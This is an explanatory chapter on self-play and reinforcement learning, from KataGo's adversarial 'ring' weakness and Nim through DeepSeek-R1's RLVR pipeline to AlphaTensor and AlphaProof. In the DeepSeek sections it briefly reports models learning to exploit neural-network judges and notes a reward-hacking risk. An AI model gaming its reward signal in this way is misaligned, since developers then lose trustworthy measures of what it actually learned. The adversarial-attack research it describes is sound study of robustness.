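In self-play, a program trains only on positions that it and its recent predecessors reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses outside that range. They froze KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could use KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

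One early adversary exploited the scoring. Go programs usually train under rules where stones that are certain to be captured still count until they are actually captured. The adversary left such stones around the board and got KataGo to end the game too soon, so KataGo lost on the count. Go players objected that this was a technicality, since two people would have agreed that those stones were dead.

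In the next attack, which did not depend on scoring, the adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A competent amateur would see the danger with plenty of moves to spare, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a large part of the board at once. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs beat it easily. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) similarly describes positions that would lose against relative newcomers but easily defeat a Go program.

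People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, though less often when the adversary had not trained against them. Although the attack came from a program that played Go badly, it is superhuman knowledge by the definition above because it was new to people, demonstrably correct against these opponents, and usable in fresh games.

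*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added hand-made examples of the trap to its training. A newly trained adversary won 91% of games against this version. The second defence alternated for several rounds between training a defender against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest defender. The final defender could handle the attacks it had met, but a fresh adversary beat it in 81% of games. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An adversary beat that program in 78% of games. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the surrounded ring.

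So the defenders had learned particular examples of the trap rather than the general principle that a ring of stones, like any other group, needs empty points or a safe connection to survive. An amateur can grasp this principle from one diagram. Extra training helped the defenders much more in positions like the training examples than in other positions.

The referee made no error here, since it gives the correct winner of every game once the rules are fixed. Training on those results corrects the network's mistakes in positions that come up in self-play, but it doesn't guarantee correct play in positions that don't. If neither side ever builds the ring and then attacks it, no result will contradict the network's evaluation of the ring as safe. KataGo can beat every human in ordinary games and still be far from perfect play, which would in principle include the right answer to everything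 an opponent might try.

The game of Nim shows how a network can miss even a short general principle. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning method, known since 1901, is to write the heap sizes in binary and move so that every column contains an even number of ones. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column is odd, and taking two from the heap of 3 makes it even.

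Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. The programs did well with a few small heaps, but their learning deteriorated badly as the number of heaps grew. When the heap sizes are written in binary, perfect play depends on whether each column has an odd or even number of ones. This is difficult for a neural network to learn from examples because changing one object can reverse the answer, so the network learns little about one position from others that look like it. Self-play rewards what Zhou and Riis call a champion, which can win from the starting position, rather than an expert, which finds the right move in every position.

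### Beating the predecessor without getting better

Suppose a series of programs plays rock-paper-scissors, and each is trained only to beat the version before it. If the first always plays rock, the second will always play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every round, so testing each one only against the previous version would suggest uninterrupted progress, even though the fourth is no better than the first.

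The referee again gives the right result every time, but each result covers one game between two players, and a set of such results need not produce a consistent ranking. Elo ratings assume that it does, because they give each player a single number. No three numbers can represent paper beating rock, rock beating scissors and scissors beating paper.

The unbeatable strategy in this game is to choose randomly, playing each option a third of the time. It breaks even on average against everyone. The cycling lineage never finds this strategy, although its versions taken together play each option equally often. So one remedy is to keep old opponents in the training games. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for a war game. Only about a third of AlphaStar's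 main training games were against its current self. Most of the others were against earlier versions, and some were against programs trained specifically to find its weaknesses.

AlphaGo Zero did not need such an elaborate method. Silver and colleagues saw neither cycling nor catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. This is probably partly because reading further ahead in Go helps against almost any opponent. Sampling each training batch at random from the last 500,000 games may also have helped, since each batch then included play by many recent predecessors.

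Hidden information makes cycling much more likely, because players have to mix their choices as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Ataraxos deals with it by damping each update. The version of the formula that it uses during its search, and which closely resembles its training rule, is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\left[e^{q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\beta}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

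Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy, and $\rho$ is a fixed, nearly random policy. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a large $\alpha$ pulls it towards random play.

A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of this player, rock scores 0 on average, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. An undamped successor would therefore play only paper. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1.8$, the successor instead plays rock about 48% of the time, paper 29% and scissors 23%. As the update is repeated, the policy spirals in towards playing each move a third of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0, nothing pulls the policy towards random play, and it slowly spirals outwards.

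A permanent pull towards random play would make a Stratego program weak, so Sokota and colleagues reduced it during training, from 0.05 at the start to about 0.002 at the end, and also made the updates smaller. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost the variety in its play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The program remained underdeveloped when they reduced it too slowly.

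They also tested directly for cycles by having every pair of 22 checkpoints from the training run play at least 2,000 games. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones, including those from much earlier in the run, which would not happen if the lineage were cycling. This is better evidence of progress than matches between neighbouring checkpoints, but every opponent still came from the same lineage, and a test like this would not have exposed KataGo's weakness. The games against Niemeijer, who spent three weeks looking for a flaw, partly address this concern, but no one has reported training an adversary against Ataraxos the way Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

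A network's weights can also be averaged. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. They kept a running average of the network's weights over recent updates, and the averaged network consistently played better than the latest one. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. Sokota and colleagues found that averaging made Ataraxos's results more consistent between training runs, and that it played as well as, or slightly better than, it did without averaging.

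### Conventions that only copies understand

A two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided the players take turns at each side. Researchers can use self-play to look for this strategy without knowing who the opponent will be. Cooperative games have no equivalent strategy that is safe with every partner, because the right move depends on how the partner will interpret it.

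Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players may give only limited hints, such as which of a partner's cards are red. Good teams give these hints extra meanings. A hint about a red card might mean "play this one now", and with practice a team can agree on dozens of such meanings. Programs that train together also develop these codes, and the rules don't favour one code over another that works equally well.

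*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A program training with its own copy will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Two programs trained separately will each have settled on one of the nine, so they have a 1 in 9 chance of matching and score 0.11 on average. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play doesn't lead to it because the other nine score higher.

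Hanabi programs failed in the same way. Programs trained with a leading self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves. When Hu and colleagues paired programs from separate training runs, the average fell to about 2.5. Their method, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for one partner during training, so that codes such as "red means discard" stop working. With human partners, a program trained this way averaged roughly 16 points, compared with 9 for the self-play program.

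Ataraxos also set new records in Hanabi for teams of two to five players. In two-player games, it averaged 24.65 points and achieved a perfect score 78% of the time. Its partners were copies of itself, so these results don't show how well it would play with a person.

Something similar can happen within a single program's search. When Ataraxos looks ahead in Stratego, it uses its own network to simulate the opponent. Normally the damping keeps its choice close to what the network would have played without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the damping, the program's rating against other opponents fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 that the network achieved with no search. The search had found moves that exploited the network's own quirks but worked badly against other opponents.

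In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and none gets far without help from rivals. Even in the version without messages, players signal their intentions through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA with no human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its way of playing was incompatible with that of programs that had first learned from people. DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, using different conventions about who helps whom and when.

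The rules of these games determine the score exactly, but a score of 24 in Hanabi measures only how well a particular team plays together. Training on that score improves the team's play, including any private codes its members share. To build a good partner for people, a developer has to involve people in the process somehow.

The same Diplomacy researchers did so by changing the policy that training pulls the program towards. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), they penalised a program for straying from a policy learned from human games, which has roughly the role that nearly random play has in Ataraxos's formula. The program could still improve on human moves when there was enough to gain, but had no incentive to develop a private code. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the program,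 both called Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

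## Language models trained on their own checked answers

Language models can use AlphaGo Zero's loop in mathematics and programming, with a substitute for each part. Training starts from a base model instead of random weights, and the model works on questions that people have collected, usually with answers, instead of positions from its own games. The model replaces tree search with many separate attempts (called rollouts) at each question, or with one long attempt in which it writes out its reasoning, checks it and tries again. A program called a verifier does the job of the rules in Go by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code against a set of tests. The model then learns to write more attempts like those that passed, instead of learning to predict the moves chosen by tree search. Developers call this step fine-tuning when the model trains directly on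 examples.

Making many attempts gives better results than making one because the verifier can pick out the correct ones. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 32 attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution. At 1% the chance is 28%, and if the model never solves the problem, more attempts don't help. AlphaGo Zero can also use its search in real matches, because the search finds better moves without being given the right one. Picking the correct attempt out of 32, by contrast, requires an answer key or a set of tests, which the person asking a question often doesn't have.

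### Keeping the correct attempts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the idea to GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning wherever the answer is correct.
3. Where the answer is wrong, the program gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model gets there, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
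4. The original GPT-J trains on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Each model therefore passes on only text to its successor.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it was only shown worked examples and 60.0% after training to give answers without reasoning. The full procedure raised its score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly. Without the hints, GPT-J scored 68.8%. A model trained without hints learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. The hints let it learn from some of the questions it had failed. They made little difference in grade-school mathematics, where the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them.

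The verifier in this procedure checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right about a fifth of the time, and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer can enter the training set. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's attempts more random to find more correct answers, but this also produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and the trained models got worse. The procedure also requires a model with some initial ability, and it failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

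Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried a similar procedure, ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They left out the hints because, in early trials, hints had led to many more correct answers with wrong reasoning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the base model on these solutions.

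Repeating the loop soon stopped helping much. In mathematics, the largest model scored 41% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds were still better than a single round with three times as many attempts, which reached 40.3%. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test scores. Scores on the training problems kept rising, so the model was probably overfitting, or learning those particular problems too closely.

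Singh and colleagues also compared restarting each round from the base model with continuing from the previous round's weights. The two methods did about equally well on the kind of programming problems used in training, but restarting did substantially better on a different programming test. Passing on only the text generated by the previous model, and not its weights, seems to have reduced overfitting.

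The model also improved more when trained on its own solutions than on human ones, even when both sets had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so questions. This may be because its own solutions were closer to what it would normally write. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

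### Scoring attempts against each other

STaR's filter approximates a standard formula in reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb E\left[\mathbb 1(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

For question $x_i$, the model $M$ writes reasoning $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$. The last part of the formula is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more probable. $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the answer matches the correct answer $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, so a wrong attempt has no effect.

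Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also learn from wrong attempts, and it updates the weights throughout training instead of restarting each round. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same question, a verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

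$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. The two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt scores $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If only one attempt had been correct, its score would have been +2.65, so each success has a larger effect when successes are rare.

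If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from that question, so RLVR needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(u_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(u_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

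Here $u_i$ is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. If a correct attempt becomes 10% more probable, $u_i$ is 1.1. The clip function removes the reward for further increases once $u_i$ goes above $1+\varepsilon$. In one stage of training, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a good attempt could become eleven times as probable before the limit applied. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a saved copy of itself, and the small number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change without permanently holding the model near its starting point.

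An older method called PPO trains a second network to forecast the reward from a partly written answer, much like AlphaGo Zero's value estimate. Forecasting is difficult in long reasoning because the model may later correct its mistakes. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids training a second large network. PPO also has a setting, $\lambda$, that plays much the same role as in TD-Gammon's formula. When $\lambda$ is 1, the final reward counts in full for every step. In one test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 but came close when $\lambda$ was 1.

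Training applies one score to every step of an attempt. It can therefore make a pointless detour more probable because the solution was correct, or make nine good steps less probable because they appeared with one bad step in a wrong solution. Over many attempts, steps that help should appear more often in correct solutions, so these errors can partly average out.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied RLVR to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first full run. Simple rules rewarded an attempt for getting the right answer or passing the tests, and separately for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network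 as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts at each question, which requires no answer key, raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, although the training did not directly reward length. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) after step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped, apparently because the old limit had been restricting the model.

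R1-Zero also increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and partway through training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it did so. RLVR gave it no examples of this, but the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select. R1-Zero therefore built on human reasoning and probably on the output of another company's models.

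### What R1 inherited

R1-Zero was strong in mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore made a more general model, R1, in four stages. The table gives the intermediate models' percentage scores on two mathematics competitions (AIME and the Chinese high school olympiad, CNMO) and on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

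| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on V3-Base | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on thousands of edited solutions | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | RLVR on Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, including correct solutions by Dev2 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

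DeepSeek trained Dev1 on some of R1-Zero's solutions, heavily edited, but did not start from R1-Zero's weights. R1-Zero made several attempts at each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and readable reasoning. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 usually writes "I". Guo and colleagues attribute R1's lifelike style mainly to their own choices and warn that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

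Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but its AIME score was almost 19 points lower. Training on a few thousand edited solutions transferred only part of R1-Zero's ability. Another round of RLVR, starting from Dev1's weights, recovered most of the loss. This round also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made its answers more readable but slightly less accurate.

DeepSeek then used Dev2 to produce text on a much larger scale, sampling several solutions per question and keeping about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other work, partly reusing data from DeepSeek-V3, its earlier general-purpose chatbot model. Where simple rules could not check a reasoning answer, V3 compared it with the known answer. In the final stage, DeepSeek trained R1 starting from Dev3's weights, adding models trained to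 judge helpfulness and safety to the exact checks. It used these models' preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Older models also helped build the verifiers. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases for competition programming problems. DeepSeek then checked the tests against people's past submissions, discarding any test that a correct submission failed and selecting tests that incorrect ones failed. V3 judged 66,000 pairs of answers, and DeepSeek used those judgments to train its model of helpfulness.

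R1 was more useful than R1-Zero overall, but it lost some of R1-Zero's ability. It scored 9 points lower on CNMO, and 71.5% against 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Several things changed between the two models, including the style, the language reward and the range of tasks, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of passing on edited text. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have had potential beyond what people would think to write.

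### From R1 to DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's next numbered generation had a new design and different sizes, so it could not simply continue from the old weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company pre-trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens from an expanded version of V3's training data. It filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced by software to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. Later in training, however, DeepSeek relied heavily on selected model output.

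After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. It fine-tuned each one on examples from its field, then trained it with GRPO, using settings close to those for earlier DeepSeek models. For tasks without an exact check, the model itself graded the answers against written criteria. The clearest link to R1 is the method, which DeepSeek's engineers carried from one project to the next. DeepSeek described the fine-tuning examples only as high-quality material from each field, so it is unclear how many came from older models.

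More than ten of these specialists then taught a single model. The student writes its own answer, and at each token the teachers give their probabilities for what should come next. Training reduces

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's policy, $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist's and $w_i$ sets how much that specialist counts. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives two possible words 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, it is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's.

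The specialist's probabilities give the student more information than a finished solution would, because they also show which other words would have been nearly as good and which would have been mistakes. The Hex apprentice benefited similarly from learning how the search divided its simulations. The student also gets feedback on its own partial answers, including bad ones that a specialist would seldom write. DeepSeek had previously combined skills with a mixed stage of reinforcement learning. It replaced that stage entirely with this method, which it says largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed training or merging weights.

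### Disclosed and suspected inheritance

In January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, one outside commentator argued that a model like o3's predecessor, o1, existed largely to produce training data for the next model. If o1 solved a problem after many dead ends, OpenAI could remove them and train o3 on the shorter solution, and o3 would then need less computation to solve similar problems. In that case, it could make sense to spend far more on an answer than any customer would pay, and perhaps to keep the strongest model private while releasing a cheaper one trained on that model's output.

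This was an inference about OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group, noted in 2025 that most leading developers had disclosed little about how they trained reasoning models. OpenAI published a chart showing that o3 used ten times as much training computation as o1. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly referred to reasoning training, because an early version of o1 on the same chart scored about 25% on AIME with around one ten-thousandth of o3's computation. The chart does not show who or what wrote o3's training examples.

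DeepSeek's disclosures fit the commentator's argument much better. R1-Zero's solutions became training material for R1, and V4's specialists served as teachers. Epoch AI also identified two cases across companies, in which Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on data generated by DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini.

These inherited examples may have saved a great deal of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. The share was less than 1% for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose test scores were comparable to R1's, and less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. These figures leave out the cost of training the models that supplied the examples, so they don't show what it would have cost a company to reach the same level without a predecessor. The base models also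 differed greatly in size and cost, which affects the percentages.

### Bringing search back

Neither making many attempts nor reasoning at length uses the explicit tree search that guides a Go program. Singh and colleagues had suggested adding such a search to their loop, and rStar-Math, a Microsoft project from January 2025, did something similar with small models. It searched over possible solution steps and trained two models on the results, one to write steps and one to rate how promising each step was. Both models then guided the next search.

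Microsoft's researchers ran four rounds of this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. A much larger DeepSeek model supplied the solutions for the first round, and the small model's own searches supplied them for later rounds. The researchers trained three other models directly on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's last round. The later rounds are evidence that a small model can build on its own searches once it has a good start, but not that it could have made that start alone. The loop still meets Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, which allows a teacher model. The three other models mostly show that the loop's results can be passed to other models as text.

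In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) took their search data from board games instead. They trained MuZero-style programs through self-play, then recorded 50 simulations at each of many positions. Each record contains the chosen move, how often the search visited the alternatives and some of the continuations it explored. They replayed the records under the rules of the game and discarded any they could not reproduce. They turned the rest into written explanations that compare the chosen move with an alternative and, where possible, include the opponent's reply. They also added questions about the board, such as which moves were legal, because a model can pick a good move while misreading the position.

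In one version of the training, the teacher is a fixed copy of the language model that is given the explanation. The student is given only the board, the rules and the legal moves. It writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, much as V4 learned from its specialists.

Training the small model Qwen3-4B-Base further on only these game records raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. Its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The size of the gains depended on the starting model. The game programs did not change as the language model learned, so its improvement did not lead to better searches, whereas in AlphaGo Zero a stronger network improves the search.

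## New results in mathematics and algorithms

Most of the training described so far used mathematics problems with known answers. To discover something new, a program needs an unsolved problem and a way to check solutions without an answer key. Matrix multiplication offers both, and DeepMind turned it into a game for a program based on AlphaZero.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and much of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. The method taught in school takes eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a larger matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of blocks, and the blocks can be multiplied the same way. For two 4×4 matrices, Strassen's method takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead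 of 64.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, built AlphaTensor to look for shorter methods. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the entries of the two matrices and $c_k$ the entries of the result, a method with $R$ multiplications has the form

$$m_r=\Big(\sum_i u_i^{(r)}a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j^{(r)}b_j\Big),\qquad c_k=\sum_{r=1}^{R}w_k^{(r)}m_r$$

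The lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ contain small integers, such as those from −2 to 2. $u$ and $v$ determine which entries the method combines before each multiplication, and $w$ determines where it uses the product.

The board for the game is a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. It has a 1 in cell $(i,j,k)$ if $a_ib_j$ is part of $c_k$, and a 0 otherwise. In the 2×2 case, $c_1=a_1b_1+a_2b_3$, so cells (1,1,1) and (2,3,1) each contain a 1, and the whole table contains eight 1s. On each move, the player picks a $u$, a $v$ and a $w$ and subtracts $u_iv_jw_k$ from every cell. The aim is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Removing the 1s one at a time takes eight moves, which is the school method. Strassen's method takes seven because its moves change many cells at once, and the unwanted changes cancel out.

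The player loses one point for each move and more for running out of moves. Reaching a table of zeros proves that the method works for all matrices, so the verifier is exact even when nobody knows the best solution. For most matrix sizes of interest, the player has more than a trillion possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go, so the search considers only a sample that the network proposes.

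The network learned from its own finished games and from random puzzles. The researchers built each puzzle backwards, choosing the moves first and adding up their effects to get the starting table. Training on both sources worked substantially better than training on either alone. Neither source included methods that people had found, but the researchers did contribute the idea of the game, which rests on decades of mathematics, and their knowledge of its symmetries. They used one symmetry to start each game from a different but equivalent table, which made the games more varied.

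AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49. This was the first improvement in about 50 years, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched the 49, though in more than 14,000 essentially different ways. It did reduce the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. These discoveries count as superhuman knowledge in the strict sense used for games, since people can apply them to larger matrices.

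Google DeepMind's 2025 *AlphaEvolve* paper describes a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. It also works for ordinary numbers, which AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method does not cover. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite programs, and an automatic test selects the best ones for use in later prompts. The improvements accumulate in a store of programs while the models' weights stay the same, so this discovery required no training on the results.

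AlphaDev applied AlphaTensor's approach to sorting, which computers do constantly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) again treats the task as a single-player game. The program adds one low-level instruction at a time, and its reward depends on whether the finished routine sorts correctly and how fast it runs. It found previously unknown routines for very short lists, and a widely used C++ library adopted them. Such short lists have few possible orders (six for three different numbers), so a test can cover every case.

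### AlphaProof

For proofs, the equivalent of a table of zeros is a proof that passes a checker. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. At each stage, Lean displays the available assumptions and what remains to be proved, and the user enters a command called a tactic. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, one tactic introduces P, Q and the assumption that both are true, and a second completes the proof by simplifying the goal.

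DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treats theorem proving in Lean as a game. A network with 3 billion weights reads Lean's display, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search like AlphaZero's tries the tactics in Lean, with a one-point penalty for each. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest. Because there is no opponent, the program never has to commit to a step and can keep extending the same tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

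A program that learns to prove theorems needs many different statements to practise on, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. People had written far too few statements in Lean, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. It produced around 80 million Lean statements, including several translations of each problem. The translations were often wrong; on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model succeeded 60% of the time. AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem, because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

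AlphaProof also helped train its own translator. For some problems, experts had written a correct Lean version. When the translator produced another version, AlphaProof tried to prove that the two were equivalent, and the translations for which it succeeded became training examples for the next translator. This process expanded the collection from about 7,000 examples to 70,000. It resembles STaR, with a proof of equivalence in place of a matching answer.

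Unlike AlphaTensor, AlphaProof started with a lot of human mathematics. Its network first learned to predict text in 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In the reinforcement learning that followed, 90% of each training batch came from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof had completed, with failed attempts left out, and the other 10% came from Mathlib.

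DeepMind tested the network before reinforcement learning and at intervals during it, and the share of unfamiliar competition problems it solved rose throughout. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations. Earlier checkpoints could not match that even with far more simulations. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network had learned during training some of what it had previously needed search to find.

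AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a single hard problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof practises on these and keeps returning to the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem, measured in time on one TPU, a Google AI chip. Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.

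| Method | Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

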